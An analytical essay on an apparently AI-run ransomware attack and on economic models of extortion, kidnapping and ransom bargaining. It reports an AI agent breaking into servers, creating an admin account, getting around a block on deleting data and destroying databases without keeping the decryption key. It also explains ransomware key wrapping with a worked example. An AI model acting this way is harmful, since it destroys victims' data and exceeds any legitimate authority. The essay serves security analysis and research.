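# Whether autonomous attack agents make extortion more destructive

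## How ransomware works, and the attack that kept no key

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's data, making it unreadable, so that the attacker can demand payment for a decryptor, the tool or key that restores the data. A wiper destroys data beyond recovery, either by design or because of a fault in the software.

On July 1, 2026, the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware attack in which an AI model carried out the intrusion. Sysdig named the attacker JADEPUFFER. The model encrypted part of a company's database and left a ransom note, but by Sysdig's account it kept no copy of the key. Paying the ransom would not have recovered the data, so the attack had the effect of a wiper. People who extort money for a living have an obvious reason to avoid this outcome, so the case raises the question of whether AI agents doing the same work will be more destructive.

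### The attack in order

The main account of the attack is *JADEPUFFER* (2026), by Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research. He assessed the attack as the first documented extortion operation that a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) ran from end to end. It began on a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications with language models. The server was exposed to the internet and had a flaw that let outsiders run code on it without logging in. The US government had already added the flaw to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025.

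From this server, the agent searched for passwords, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI services, copied Langflow's own database, and probed the internal network. It also set up a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

The intended target was a separate production server, one that runs a business's live services. Clark said in *JADEPUFFER* (2026), a late-August episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, that it belonged to a third party. The server held a MySQL database and Nacos, which stores the settings other programs need to find one another and run. The agent logged in to the database with the credentials of its most powerful account, tried several routes into Nacos at once, and created an administrator account for itself. Its first login with that account failed. Thirty-one seconds later it sent corrected code, and the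 next login worked.

To begin the extortion, the agent generated a key, made an encrypted copy of all 1,342 configuration records in Nacos, and deleted the original table and its history table. It left a note in the database with a demand, a Bitcoin address and an email address. Two minutes later it wrote the note again with the exact number of records.

The agent then deleted whole databases, including some that, judging by their names, held customer and user data. When the server blocked one deletion, the agent worked out why and got around the block. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, said on the podcast that the extortion phase, from the start of the attack on the production database to its destruction, took about 30 minutes.

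Three details decide whether a payment could have achieved anything.

The encryption key was random, and the agent's code printed it once to the screen. Clark found nothing in the code that saved the key or sent it anywhere, and concluded that the records are unrecoverable even if the victim pays. But the key may have survived for a time in the agent's session log, because an agent of this kind reads the output of its commands before choosing its next step, and this one plainly did so throughout the attack. Sysdig could not see the agent's side of the connection, so it could not check this. The captured code does show that the agent took no step to preserve the key, although it corrected a number in the ransom note.

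The deleted databases could be restored only from a copy, not with a key. A comment in the agent's code described the data as "already backed up" to a particular internet address, but Clark found no evidence that anything had been sent there. In the ransom note, the agent wrongly listed customer data among the things it had encrypted. The code that Clark published encrypts only configuration records, and the agent deleted the customer databases later.

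The payment address is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so it will have appeared many times in language models' training data. It is also a live wallet, with 737 confirmed transactions and about 46 bitcoin received, and every deposit was moved out immediately. Clark says that either the model reproduced the address from memory, in which case a ransom would have gone to a stranger, or the operator controls the wallet and supplied the address. Sysdig's data cannot show which happened.

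The security company Trend Micro is more certain. Its paper *The Signs Were There* treats the wallet as a placeholder the attacker didn't control and the backup address as probably invented by the model. Its evidence about the wallet is that the address appears in public documentation, but Clark already knew that, and it doesn't show who holds the address today. The paper's overall verdict is that the attack was "closer to destruction than to a working extortion scheme". The lost key and the deleted databases are enough to support that verdict, whoever controls the wallet.

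### What people did

Many accounts of the case described an attack without human involvement. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, summarized it as an attack "with no human directing it". *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), says the agent acted "without human intervention", and WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* uses the same phrase. Trend Micro went further and wrote that nobody had picked the target.

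Sysdig's later clarification contradicts that. According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Clark explained that a human set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chose the victim, and the model did the rest. On the podcast, Clark said more generally, "I think there's always a human behind it."

ITPro does not give the evidence for the clarification, but it would help answer a question the July 1 report left open. The agent already had the credentials for the production database when it got there, and Sysdig had never seen it collect them. Clark wrote at the time that their origin was unknown, and a person supplying them would explain how the agent had them.

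The evidence does support a narrower claim, that a model rather than a person did the work between the break-in and the damage. The agent issued more than 600 distinct pieces of code in a short time, many with comments explaining the purpose of each step, which people rarely write in code they will use once. Sysdig also had more direct evidence. It had planted encoded paragraphs of ordinary prose on the Langflow server, some in rare languages, that mentioned the location of a resource. A conventional scanning program would have found nothing in them to extract. The intruder went to the location, so something had read and understood the text.

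These signs show who or what carried out the steps, but not what the operator had asked for, because Sysdig never saw the agent's configuration or its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work). The same captured code could have followed an instruction to "encrypt the database and leave a ransom note" or one to "extort this company and make sure we can restore its data", and the agent's failure would look quite different depending on which it received.

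Sysdig gave the name JADEPUFFER to the operator, but secondhand reports soon applied it to the AI. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, objected to this in comments reported by Scholes (2026) in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*. Walton thinks a human directed the model, and that this person looks like an amateur for letting an agent encrypt a system without making sure the keys were saved.

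### Operator, attack agent and literal subgoal

The operator, whom economists would call the principal, is the person or group that deploys an attack agent and hopes to profit from it. The attack agent is the AI model that plans and carries out the steps of the intrusion, responding to results as they come in. In the JADEPUFFER case, the operator chose the company, and the agent chose how to create an administrator account and what to try when the login failed.

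Dividing the work this way creates a risk that a lone human attacker does not face. The operator wants money, and encrypting the database helps only if the operator can later decrypt it. Someone who encrypts files to get paid will normally see that they need to keep the key, even if nobody tells them to. An agent told to encrypt files might treat encryption as the whole job. A literal subgoal is a task like this, which was meant to serve a further end but which the agent pursues as if it were the end itself.

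An operator might tell an agent to break in, encrypt data, leave a ransom note and report back. The agent could do all of this and still wreck the operator's business, because it was never told to keep the decryption key. JADEPUFFER's record is consistent with this explanation, but also with a coding mistake or an operator who did not care whether victims could recover their data.

### Who holds the key

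Whether encrypted data can come back depends on where the key ends up, and a little arithmetic is enough to show why.

Bulk data calls for symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to lock and unlock the data. For example, if a record is the number 4071 and the key is 8, encryption adds 8 to each digit and keeps only the last digit of each sum. The 4 becomes 2 (from 12), the 0 becomes 8, the 7 becomes 5 (from 15) and the 1 becomes 9, so the stored record is 2859. Anyone who knows the key can recover 4071 by subtracting 8 from each digit, first adding 10 to any digit smaller than 8.

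A victim without the key could try all ten digits. Real ciphers prevent this by having too many possible keys to try. The ransom note named AES-256, the standard AES cipher with a 256-bit key. Clark points out that the MySQL function the agent used defaults to 128 bits, so the note may have overstated the encryption's strength. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because a 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and a machine testing a trillion per second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all.

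The extortionist needs to keep a key that the victim can't get, but the encryption happens on the victim's machine, so the key has to be there while it runs. If the key stays there afterwards, the victim can find it and recover the files without paying. If the software sends the key out over the network, the connection may fail, or a defender may record the traffic and read the key from it. If the software deletes the key without sending it, nobody can decrypt the files, including the extortionist.

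Key wrapping solves the problem by adding a second kind of encryption that uses a pair of keys. Anything encrypted with the public key can be decrypted only with the matching private key. The extortionist makes the pair in advance, builds the public key into the ransomware and keeps the private key secret. On the victim's machine, the ransomware generates a fresh symmetric key, encrypts the data with it, encrypts ("wraps") the symmetric key with the public key, and erases the unwrapped original. The wrapped key can then be left unhidden next to the encrypted data, because it is useless without the private key.

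In the same toy example, the symmetric key was 8. Let the public key be the pair (3, 33), which wraps a number by raising it to the power of 3, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. Since 8<sup>3</sup> is 512, and 512 divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 17, the wrapped key is 17. The victim's machine now holds 2859 and 17, but no longer holds the 8. The extortionist's private key is 7, and unwrapping follows the same rule with 7 in place of 3. Dividing 17<sup>7</sup>, which is 410,338,673, by 33 leaves a remainder of 8. The recovered 8 turns 2859 back into 4071.

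To work out the 7, the victim would have to split 33 into its prime factors, 3 and 11. That is easy for 33, but no publicly known method can do it in a practical time for the numbers ransomware uses, which have more than 600 digits. With this design, the extortionist also doesn't need to collect anything during the attack, because the victim can send the wrapped key with the payment and the extortionist can unwrap it and return it. Later in July, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) described a second attack by the same operator, in which the ransomware wrapped its keys this way.

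The possible arrangements compare as follows.

| Where the symmetric key ends up | Who can restore the data | What a payment can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Left readable on the victim's machine | The victim | Nothing the victim lacks |
| Sent unwrapped to the operator | The operator, and anyone who intercepted the key | A decryptor |
| Wrapped, with the private key in the operator's hands | The operator | A decryptor |
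| Discarded by everyone | Nobody | Nothing |

By Sysdig's account, the 1,342 records fall in the last row. In the two rows above it, the victim still has to rely on the release promise, the extortionist's commitment to end the harm if the victim pays. An operator who holds the key can choose whether to keep that promise, but one without the key cannot keep it even if they want to.

A company with a clean, recent backup that the intruder could not reach can restore its data without the key, so it can ignore the ransom demand in every row of the table. It could also restore databases that an agent had deleted outright.

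### Three meanings of "more destruction"

The claim that attack agents make extortion more destructive can mean several things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on another. Each compares extortion by agents with the human baseline, the damage that extortion run by people already does.

Destruction per attack is the average amount that a victim permanently loses, including victims who pay, refuse to pay or restore from backups. Destruction per paying victim is the average amount that victims who pay the ransom fail to get back. Total destruction is the loss across all attacks in a given period, so it depends on both the number of attacks and how much each one destroys.

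JADEPUFFER is a single, incomplete observation of the loss per attack. Nobody has disclosed who the victim was, and Clark reports no payment and does not say whether the company had backups. If the key is really gone, we can reasonably deduce that a victim who paid would have got nothing back. A single attack also cannot show how many others will follow.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ransomware locks ten units of data for each of ten victims. Four restore everything from backups, three pay and three refuse. If the operators hold working keys and honor payment, only the three who refuse lose their data, a total of 30 units. If the keys are gone, the three who pay lose theirs too, and the total doubles to 60 units although the amount of data locked is the same.

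| Scenario | Attacks | Average loss per attack | Loss per paying victim | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, keys kept | 100 | 3 | 0 | 300 |
| Agents, keys lost | 100 | 6 | 10 | 600 |
| Agents, keys lost, fewer attacks | 40 | 6 | 10 | 240 |
| Agents, keys kept, more attacks | 300 | 3 | 0 | 900 |

With the number of attacks held at 100, losing the keys doubles the total, and the whole increase falls on the people who pay. Victims with backups are no worse off than before, and neither are those who would have refused anyway. (The units count only data. A victim who pays and receives nothing has lost the ransom as well.)

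In the third scenario, each attack does twice the damage of the human version, but the total is still lower because there are fewer attacks. The fourth has the largest total, even though every agent keeps its keys and every paying victim recovers in full. How cheap attacks become is therefore a much better indicator of that outcome than whether agents keep their keys. Deleting data outright, as JADEPUFFER's agent did after the encryption, would raise the loss per attack further in any of the scenarios, because a key cannot restore data when no encrypted copy remains.

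## Why an extortionist who wants money has reason to release

A ransom demand combines a threat to cause or prolong harm if the victim does not pay with a promise to release the data if the victim does. To get paid, an extortionist needs the victim to believe both. A victim who doubts the threat can ignore the demand, and one who believes the threat but doubts the promise should ignore it too, because the data is lost either way.

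### Why a threat needs a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about nuclear weapons. In a passage reproduced in the online notes *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, he argues that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it carries an implicit promise to spare them if they comply. A country that expects to be bombed whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

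Reid Pauly, a political scientist, calls this promise coercive assurance. His *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) argues that scholars have mostly explained the success of coercion by how credible and severe the threats were, and have paid too little attention to whether the target believed it could avoid the punishment. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* states the assurance plainly: "if you comply, I will not harm you."

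An extortionist has to sound both dangerous and restrained, which is difficult. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his 2025 book, Pauly argues that the steps coercers take to strengthen their threats undermine their assurances. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* traces the credibility of an assurance to the coercer's power and reputation for restraint.

A ransomware extortionist proves it can do damage by encrypting a company's records. Wiping other databases is stronger proof, but the victim loses those databases whether or not it pays, so their loss gives it no further reason to pay. JADEPUFFER's agent deleted customer databases before anyone could plausibly have paid.

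Schelling also considered a kidnapper who would like to free a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. Both would gain from a binding promise of silence, but they may find no way to make one. His extreme solution was for the prisoner to give the kidnapper material for blackmail, either by confessing to a past act or by committing one in front of the kidnapper. A ransomware operator is in an easier position, because restoring files does not release a witness. The operator's main reason to withhold them is the effort of restoring them.

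The promise is harder to make credible in double extortion, where the attacker demands payment both for decrypting data and for not publishing stolen copies. Although a victim can soon find out whether a decryptor works, it can never confirm that the attacker has erased every copy, and the attacker can come back for more money at any time. The models below mostly concern decryption.

### What a victim should pay

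Let *v* be what the data is worth to the victim and *r* the ransom. Let *q* be the chance of recovering the data after paying, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance of recovering it without paying, whether from backups or because someone finds a flaw in the encryption. Paying is worth *q* × *v* − *r* on average, and refusing is worth *q*<sub>0</sub> × *v*. The victim should pay only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means

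*r* ≤ (*q* − *q*<sub>0</sub>) × *v*.

The victim is buying an improvement in its chances. For data worth $1 million, the rule gives these limits:

| Situation | *q* | *q*<sub>0</sub> | Most the victim should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable decryptor, poor backups | 0.9 | 0.2 | $700,000 |
| Dependable decryptor, good backups | 0.9 | 0.85 | $50,000 |
| Even odds that the attacker is a fake | 0.55 | 0.2 | $350,000 |
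| Payment changes nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | $0 |

The row about fakes is based on an idea in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (Fang, Xu and Zhao, 2020). In that paper, the victim cannot tell a genuine extortionist, who sends the decryption information after payment, from a fake one, who is after something else and never replies. If both are equally likely, *q* is the average of 0.9 and 0.2, and the most the victim should pay falls by half, so genuine extortionists lose money because of the fakes.

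In the last row, paying leaves the victim's chances of recovery at 0.2, so even a victim with $100 million at stake should pay nothing. If the key was really gone, JADEPUFFER's victim was in that position with its encrypted records. But *q* is what the victim believes its chances would be if it paid, and nothing in the ransom note suggested that the key was lost. A victim who expected this attack to work like better-run ransomware could have put *q* at 0.9 and paid up to $700,000 for nothing. Lost keys therefore reduce what victims will pay only after victims learn that keys get lost.

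The rule assumes the victim is indifferent to risk. A company facing bankruptcy is not, and might pay more than the rule allows if it can find the money. Other victims will pay less. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, give the example of someone who values their files at $1,000 but will pay nothing, because they dislike dealing with criminals or don't expect to get the files back. The rule also leaves out the effect of a payment on others. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* examines how each payment encourages further attacks, including attacks on firms that had no say in the decision.

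### Why a single encounter assures nothing

Ransomware victims normally pay before they receive the decryptor, so the extortionist already has the money when deciding whether to release the files. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) uses *c* for the cost of releasing them. This cost covers matching the payment to the right victim, returning the key and, most of all, helping with files that will not decrypt.

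The extortionist keeps *r* − *c* by releasing and the full *r* by disappearing. If the two sides will never deal again and no future victim will hear what happened, disappearing is more profitable however small *c* is. A victim who expects this sets *q* equal to *q*<sub>0</sub> and pays nothing, so an extortionist who anticipates the refusal has no reason to attack.

So the freedom to cheat is a disadvantage to the extortionist. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019) prove this in *To pay or not*, using a model that includes the police. A criminal in a single encounter releases the files only if doing so costs less than *p* × *d* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of capture and *d* is the extra punishment for having destroyed the files. With a 1 percent chance of capture and an extra punishment equivalent to $50,000, the threshold is about $505, and a few hours of technical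 support could cost more than that. They expect the real threshold to be lower still, since capture is unlikely and courts will probably give the same punishment whether the criminal released the files or destroyed them.

A one-time extortionist may still release after being paid. An extortionist who loses nothing by releasing is indifferent, and some may release out of habit, but the victim has no good reason to count on it.

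### When a good name is worth the trouble

An extortionist who plans to attack again has more to lose by cheating a victim who pays. Cartwright and Cartwright study an extortionist who meets a new victim in each period. In their simplest case, victims trust the extortionist until someone pays and gets nothing back, and after that nobody pays again.

Let *s* be the share of victims who pay while trust lasts, so that each future attack brings in *s* × (*r* − *c*) on average. Let *δ* be the discount factor, meaning what a dollar expected from the next victim is worth today. It is below 1 because the extortionist may be impatient, or may be arrested or out of business by then. A dollar from the victim after that is worth *δ*<sup>2</sup>, and so on, and the whole series adds up to *δ* / (1 − *δ*). Cheating the present victim saves *c* and forfeits all the later income. Release therefore pays when

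*δ* / (1 − *δ*) × *s* × (*r* − *c*) > *c*.

In words, the discounted future income from being trusted has to exceed the cost of releasing.

This condition is usually easy to meet. Suppose that the values victims place on their data are evenly spread between zero and $1 million, and that releasing the data costs the extortionist $10,000. The most profitable ransom is $505,000, which 49.5 percent of victims will pay, and each future attack brings an average profit of about $245,000. Releasing the data is then profitable if *δ* is above roughly 0.04. Cartwright and Cartwright print 0.02 for the equivalent case because their worked formula omits the share of victims who pay. Even an operator with a 5 percent chance of ever attacking anyone else would profit from sending the decryptor.

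The weak point is the assumption that one broken promise ends all trust. Cartwright and Cartwright acknowledge that, in practice, victims pick up fragments of information from forums, search engines and people they know, so they also simulated victims who judge the extortionist by the last few people who paid. When releasing cost little and the extortionist did not discount the future, always releasing earned the most. When they raised the cost of release to a tenth of the highest valuation and lowered the discount factor *δ* to 0.9, never releasing earned the most in three of the four cases they plotted. The exception was when victims looked at only the last two payers.

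The speed at which news of a betrayal spreads can matter as much as the extortionist's patience. If one betrayal ended all trust, the same costs would make release worthwhile at any *δ* above about 0.33. With slower learning, a *δ* of 0.9 was not enough, because the extortionist could collect from many victims before the news spread.

If victims cannot tell one kind of ransomware from another, they judge each attack by the general record, which a single extortionist's conduct hardly changes. An extortionist then loses almost no future income by refusing to release files, so the best strategy is never to release them. Cartwright and Cartwright suspected that real ransomware lay somewhere in between, since a survey they cite found that about half of paying victims recovered their data. To benefit from releasing files, an extortionist therefore needs a recognizable name, but such a name attracts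 imitators. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues report that two other ransomware families, Power Worm and TeslaCrypt 2, used ransom notes copied from CryptoWall, which had a good reputation for returning files.

An extortionist who has lost the key can no longer act on this incentive, so it has to influence the earlier work of writing and testing the software. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) includes this step in its model. The operator always tries to return the data, but the probability that decryption succeeds depends on how much was invested in the software. In one of the paper's settings, an investment equal to 2 percent of the data's value gives a decryptor that works half the time. By the same formula, 90 percent reliability costs 18 percent of the data's value, though an operator can spread that cost over many victims. For a victim with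 $1 million at stake and no backups, raising reliability from 50 to 90 percent raises the most it should pay from $500,000 to $900,000.

Those figures are illustrative, since nobody measured the link between spending and reliability. Ryan and colleagues also point out that attackers encrypt in a hurry to avoid notice, which makes faults like JADEPUFFER's more likely. Such a fault will probably go undiscovered until after the victim has paid, so the operator can collect a ransom before learning of it.

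### Trust and threat as separate reputations

Victims also want to know what an extortionist does to people who refuse to pay. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two parameters for the attacker's reputation. Trust (*τ*, tau) is the reputation for releasing data after payment, and threat credibility (*κ*, kappa) is the reputation for destroying data after a refusal.

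After a payment, releasing the data takes slightly more effort than deleting it, but release builds trust and deletion reduces it. The attacker releases the data if the trust gained, plus the loss of trust avoided, is worth more than the effort of release. After a refusal, the attacker deletes the data, because returning it for free would damage *κ* by more than the goodwill is worth.

Zhang and colleagues solve the game for two situations. If *τ* is close to zero, the victim refuses to pay and the attacker deletes the data, however high *κ* is. If *τ* and *κ* are both positive and trust is worth more than the cost of release, the victim pays any ransom below both the value of the data and what the victim can afford, and the attacker releases the data.

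A single attack can move these reputations in opposite directions. An operator whose agent keeps losing keys would soon have a high *κ* and no *τ*, so under this result it could expect no ransom from an informed victim. But the result rests on generous assumptions. Zhang and colleagues choose the relative sizes of *τ*, *κ* and the costs at the outset, and they assume an accurate record of attackers' conduct, perhaps kept by insurers or on a blockchain. They note that an imperfect record pushes *τ* toward zero.

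### What the models of kidnapping add

Much of this work builds on a model of kidnapping that the game theorist Reinhard Selten published in 1976. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) restate it step by step in *Kidnapping model*. The kidnapper takes a hostage and makes a demand. The family replies with an offer no higher than the demand. If the offer is lower than the demand, the kidnapper may lose control and kill the hostage, with probability *a* × (1 − offer/demand), where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the kidnapper's aggression. A kidnapper who doesn't lose control chooses between taking the offer and killing the hostage. Finally, the police catch the kidnapper with a fixed probability.

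A calculating kidnapper always accepts the family's offer, since killing the hostage forfeits the money and risks a harsher sentence. The family knows this, so it would offer next to nothing if there were no risk that the kidnapper would kill the hostage in an outburst.

The highest demand that the family will meet in full follows from a short calculation. Leave the police aside, and let *v* now stand for what the hostage, or the data, is worth. Offering 1 percent less than a demand of *r* saves 0.01 × *r*. It also adds 0.01 × *a* to the chance of losing *v*, though in that case the family keeps the ransom. So the family pays in full as long as *r* is no more than *a* × (*v* − *r*), which rearranges to

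*r* ≤ *a* / (1 + *a*) × *v*.

With *a* at 0.5 and data worth $1 million, the best demand is about $333,000. With *a* at zero it is nothing.

Cartwright and colleagues apply this to ransomware, with files in place of the hostage, and add that a victim who pays may still lose the files through error. If that happens with probability *b*, the best demand is proportional to 1 − *b*. In the example, an error rate of 10 percent lowers it to $300,000, and a decryptor that never works lowers it to zero. They conclude that an extortionist does best with a reputation for being tough on victims who refuse and fair to those who pay.

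Destroying data because a victim refused to pay raises *a* and gives victims more reason to pay. Destroying it whatever the victim does, by losing the key or deleting databases at the start, raises *b* and gives them less reason to pay, so an agent that is more destructive in this second way gives its operator no benefit. Victims may struggle to tell the two apart, though. Cartwright and colleagues point out that someone posting on a forum will probably write only that their files were destroyed, without explaining how the bargaining went.

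Selten's model fits ransomware badly in one respect. His kidnapper gets the money only by releasing the hostage, but a ransomware operator can take the money and vanish, so the later authors had to add reputation. Selten's assumption that the chance of capture is fixed is also doubtful. Iqbal and colleagues let that chance depend on what happened to the hostage. They find that if release makes capture more likely than killing does, as Schelling's kidnapper fears, release may no longer be the better choice.

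In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) start from the victim's side and ask when a government should commit itself never to negotiate with hostage-takers. In their model, the government first decides how much to spend on security, and the terrorists then decide whether to attack. Expecting no concessions should deter them.

If terrorists attack despite a government's pledge not to make deals, and they seize someone important, the government may decide that refusing would be worse than giving in, and break its pledge. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, mention that the Reagan administration traded arms for hostages in 1985 and 1986 despite an official policy of making no deals. They argue that the pledge works only if it is credible, the government knows in advance how much harm refusing will do, the terrorists gain nothing except through negotiation,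 and security spending is high enough. They consider each of these conditions doubtful in practice.

Cartwright and colleagues adapt this model too. A company decides how much to spend on defenses, and a criminal attacks if the expected ransom exceeds the expected cost of failure. If *r* is the ransom and *f* is the cost of a failed attack, defenses deter the criminal only if they stop at least a fraction *r* / (*f* + *r*) of attempts. If the ransom is $300,000 and a failed attack costs $1,000, they must stop 99.7 percent. Deterrence is very hard when attacks are this cheap. A company that is already locked out has the same reason to pay as the government with a captured official.

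Ransomware differs from terrorist hostage-taking in two ways. First, a government faces hostage-takers repeatedly, so it benefits later from refusing now, whereas a company that refuses mostly protects other companies. Second, Cartwright and colleagues assume that ransomware criminals gain nothing from an attack unless the victim pays, while Lapan and Sandler allow for groups that welcome publicity or martyrdom and may attack even if they expect no concessions. The ransomware assumption suits an operator who wants money, but it would fail for one who wants damage or for an agent that treats encryption as the goal.

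### Bargaining over the price

The payment rule sets the most a victim should pay, but the ransom can be lower. In the example with a $700,000 limit and a $10,000 release cost, any ransom between those amounts leaves both sides better off than no deal.

The simplest way to settle the price is an ultimatum. If the extortionist names one figure and can never revise it, the victim should accept anything up to $700,000. But the extortionist will find it hard to stick to that figure after a refusal, because the key has no other use to them and $50,000 is better than nothing.

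Zhang and colleagues instead let the two sides take turns making offers, and the data loses value as the negotiation drags on because the business is losing money. Suppose that the victim's limit is $700,000 in the first round, $600,000 in the second and $500,000 in the third, and that there is no fourth. Ignore the cost of release. If the extortionist makes the offers in rounds one and three, the argument runs backwards from the end:

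- In round three, the extortionist can demand the full $500,000.
- In round two, the victim has to offer $500,000, since the extortionist can get that by waiting. The victim comes out $100,000 ahead.
- In round one, the victim accepts any demand that also leaves it $100,000 ahead, so the extortionist asks for $600,000 and the victim pays at once.

If the talks end after round two, the victim makes the last offer and can settle for almost nothing, which would leave it $600,000 ahead. The extortionist can then get only about $100,000 in round one. The exact figures mean little, because one extra round changes the ransom by half a million dollars and real negotiations have no agreed last round. A more reliable conclusion is that delay mostly hurts the victim, which explains the countdown timers in ransom notes.

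Extortionists have a further problem when they do not know what the data is worth to the victim. The economist Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good will struggle to charge a high price, because buyers will wait for a price cut. A decryptor is like a durable good because the victim needs it only once. For example, some victims might value their data at $1 million and others at $200,000, and all of them might trust the extortionist to release it once paid. Those with the more valuable data know that if they refuse today, the extortionist will assume they value it at $200,000 and ask for that amount tomorrow. If a day of downtime costs them $50,000, they will pay at most $250,000 today. If the extortionist can revise the price every hour, waiting for the next offer costs less and the price falls further.

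High downtime costs weaken this effect. When downtime costs $500,000 a day, the same victims would pay up to $700,000 to avoid waiting. A reputation for toughness also helps the attacker, because victims stop waiting for discounts from someone known never to give them. But an attacker who is too aggressive loses ransoms they could have collected. In the model of Ryan and colleagues, a lenient attacker (with an aggression parameter of 0.5) walks away from an offer of half the demand 29 percent of the time, while an aggressive one (with a parameter of 2) does so 75 percent of the time.

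The researchers disagree about whether an extortionist should haggle. Cartwright and colleagues in effect advise the criminal to work out the best price and refuse to negotiate. Zhang and colleagues reply that an attacker who does not know the most a victim will pay needs to hear counteroffers to avoid demanding too much. Both are right on their own assumptions, because refusing to negotiate works if the extortionist has estimated the victim's limit well but otherwise loses ransom payments.

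A profit-seeking extortionist has reason to release data to victims who pay, but a tough one may earn more by setting a price that most victims refuse, leaving them without their data. Suppose that 30 percent of victims value their data at $1 million and the rest at $200,000, and that the extortionist cannot tell which is which. In the model of Cartwright and colleagues, with *a* at 0.5, a ransom of about $333,000 earns an average of $100,000 per victim, although only the 30 percent pay. Everyone would pay a ransom of about $67,000, but it would earn only $67,000 per victim. The more profitable ransom leaves 70 percent of victims without their files, even though every key works. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues find something similar when the extortionist charges everyone the same price. If the number of willing payers falls in a straight line as the price rises, fewer than half of victims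 will pay the most profitable price.

### How kidnap insurance keeps releases orderly

Reputation works only if someone tells later victims how earlier ones were treated. The economist Anja Shortland has studied how this happens in kidnapping. In an interview summarized in Moontower Meta's *Notes from EconTalk*, she says that for a ransom exchange to succeed, the family has to deliver the cash, usually in unmarked notes, and trust the kidnapper to acknowledge it. The kidnapper has to trust that the police are not waiting at the handover and that the hostage will not become a witness.

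According to Shortland, such deals succeed because kidnappers expect to do business again and future victims will hear how they behaved. Local gossip may be enough to spread the reputation of a gang working in one city, but it is much less help to a foreign company whose employee has disappeared in a country it barely knows.

Specialist insurers help fill that gap. Shortland's research describes a small market centered on Lloyd's of London, in which insurers pay for experienced negotiators and share information about kidnappers. An insurer handles many cases, so it can keep track of which gangs kept their word, and it has a stake in keeping ransoms from rising. Gangs are then in effect dealing with the same party repeatedly, even when each victim is new, which gives them a reason to release hostages.

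Insurance can also encourage kidnapping. According to econlife's *predictable ransom markets* (2019), policies are kept secret because kidnappers would have more reason to take someone they knew was insured. *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes* presents a model in which the insurance market can survive even when the kidnapper and the family know everything relevant, which suggests that the market does not depend on secrecy.

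Ransomware has a looser version of the same institutions. Companies hire professional negotiators who, according to Ryan and colleagues, can estimate from earlier cases how reliable a strain's decryptor is and how its operators react to low offers. Some companies also have cyber insurance. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, which draws on interviews with 65 professionals, identifies ways insurance can make payment more or less likely, so its effect on extortionists is less clear than in Shortland's market.

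Negotiators can help only if past attacks are a guide to the next one. Past attacks are a fair guide when the same software encrypts every victim's files, because a decryptor that worked ten times will probably work again. They are a weaker guide when an agent writes new code for each intrusion. JADEPUFFER's first reported attack discarded its key, while the second used key wrapping. A negotiator who knew only about the first would have told the second victim, perhaps wrongly, that payment was pointless.

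## The case that literal agents destroy more

An extortionist's reasons for returning data help the victim only if whoever carries out the attack acts on them. A person working for a share of the ransom has the same reasons. An attack agent works from its instructions, and it could follow them exactly and still ruin the extortion.

Nobody appears to have published the full argument, but several writers state parts of it. Trend Micro judged the attack closer to destruction than to working extortion, and WatchGuard classes it as both ransomware and a wiper. The security company ZeroFox generalizes from the case in *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, which describes the code that autonomous agents currently write as unreliable and likely to produce "operationally broken extortion demands".

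None of them traces the failure to what the agent was trying to do. Callahan (2026) comes closest in *The Ransomware That Runs Itself*, writing that the agent "prioritized the encryption task over a functional extortion workflow". This is weak support because the outlet labels Callahan a "Forkast mind", which suggests that an AI wrote the article, and because Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, which would show what it was prioritizing.

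Assembled from these parts and put as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

1. After the data is encrypted, extortion for money requires several more tasks, and a victim who pays recovers the data only if the essential ones go right.
2. Operators will often give agents instructions that name the conspicuous steps, such as encrypting data and leaving a note, and omit some of the rest.
3. A person who expects a share of the ransom usually fills these gaps even if nobody tells them to, while an agent that treats encryption as the whole job does not.
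4. A gap that nobody fills usually leaves data lost. It rarely returns data to the victim for free.
5. Some victims would have paid and recovered their data if a person had run the same attack.
6. Therefore, agents of this kind destroy more data per attack, on average, than people who attack similar victims for profit.

The conclusion applies only to agents that do act literally, and how often they do is a matter for experiments.

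### What extortion requires after encryption

Encryption is a small part of the ransomware business. *Beyond the Hype*, by the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes ransomware's development to factors such as demands tailored to each victim, cryptocurrency as a cheap way to cash out, and brands that victims could trust in a negotiation. The experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) agreed that the size of a ransom depends more on the victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's sophistication. Some also argued that skill in cryptography carries over poorly to psychology and negotiation. An agent that is very good at breaking in could therefore still be very bad at collecting ransoms.

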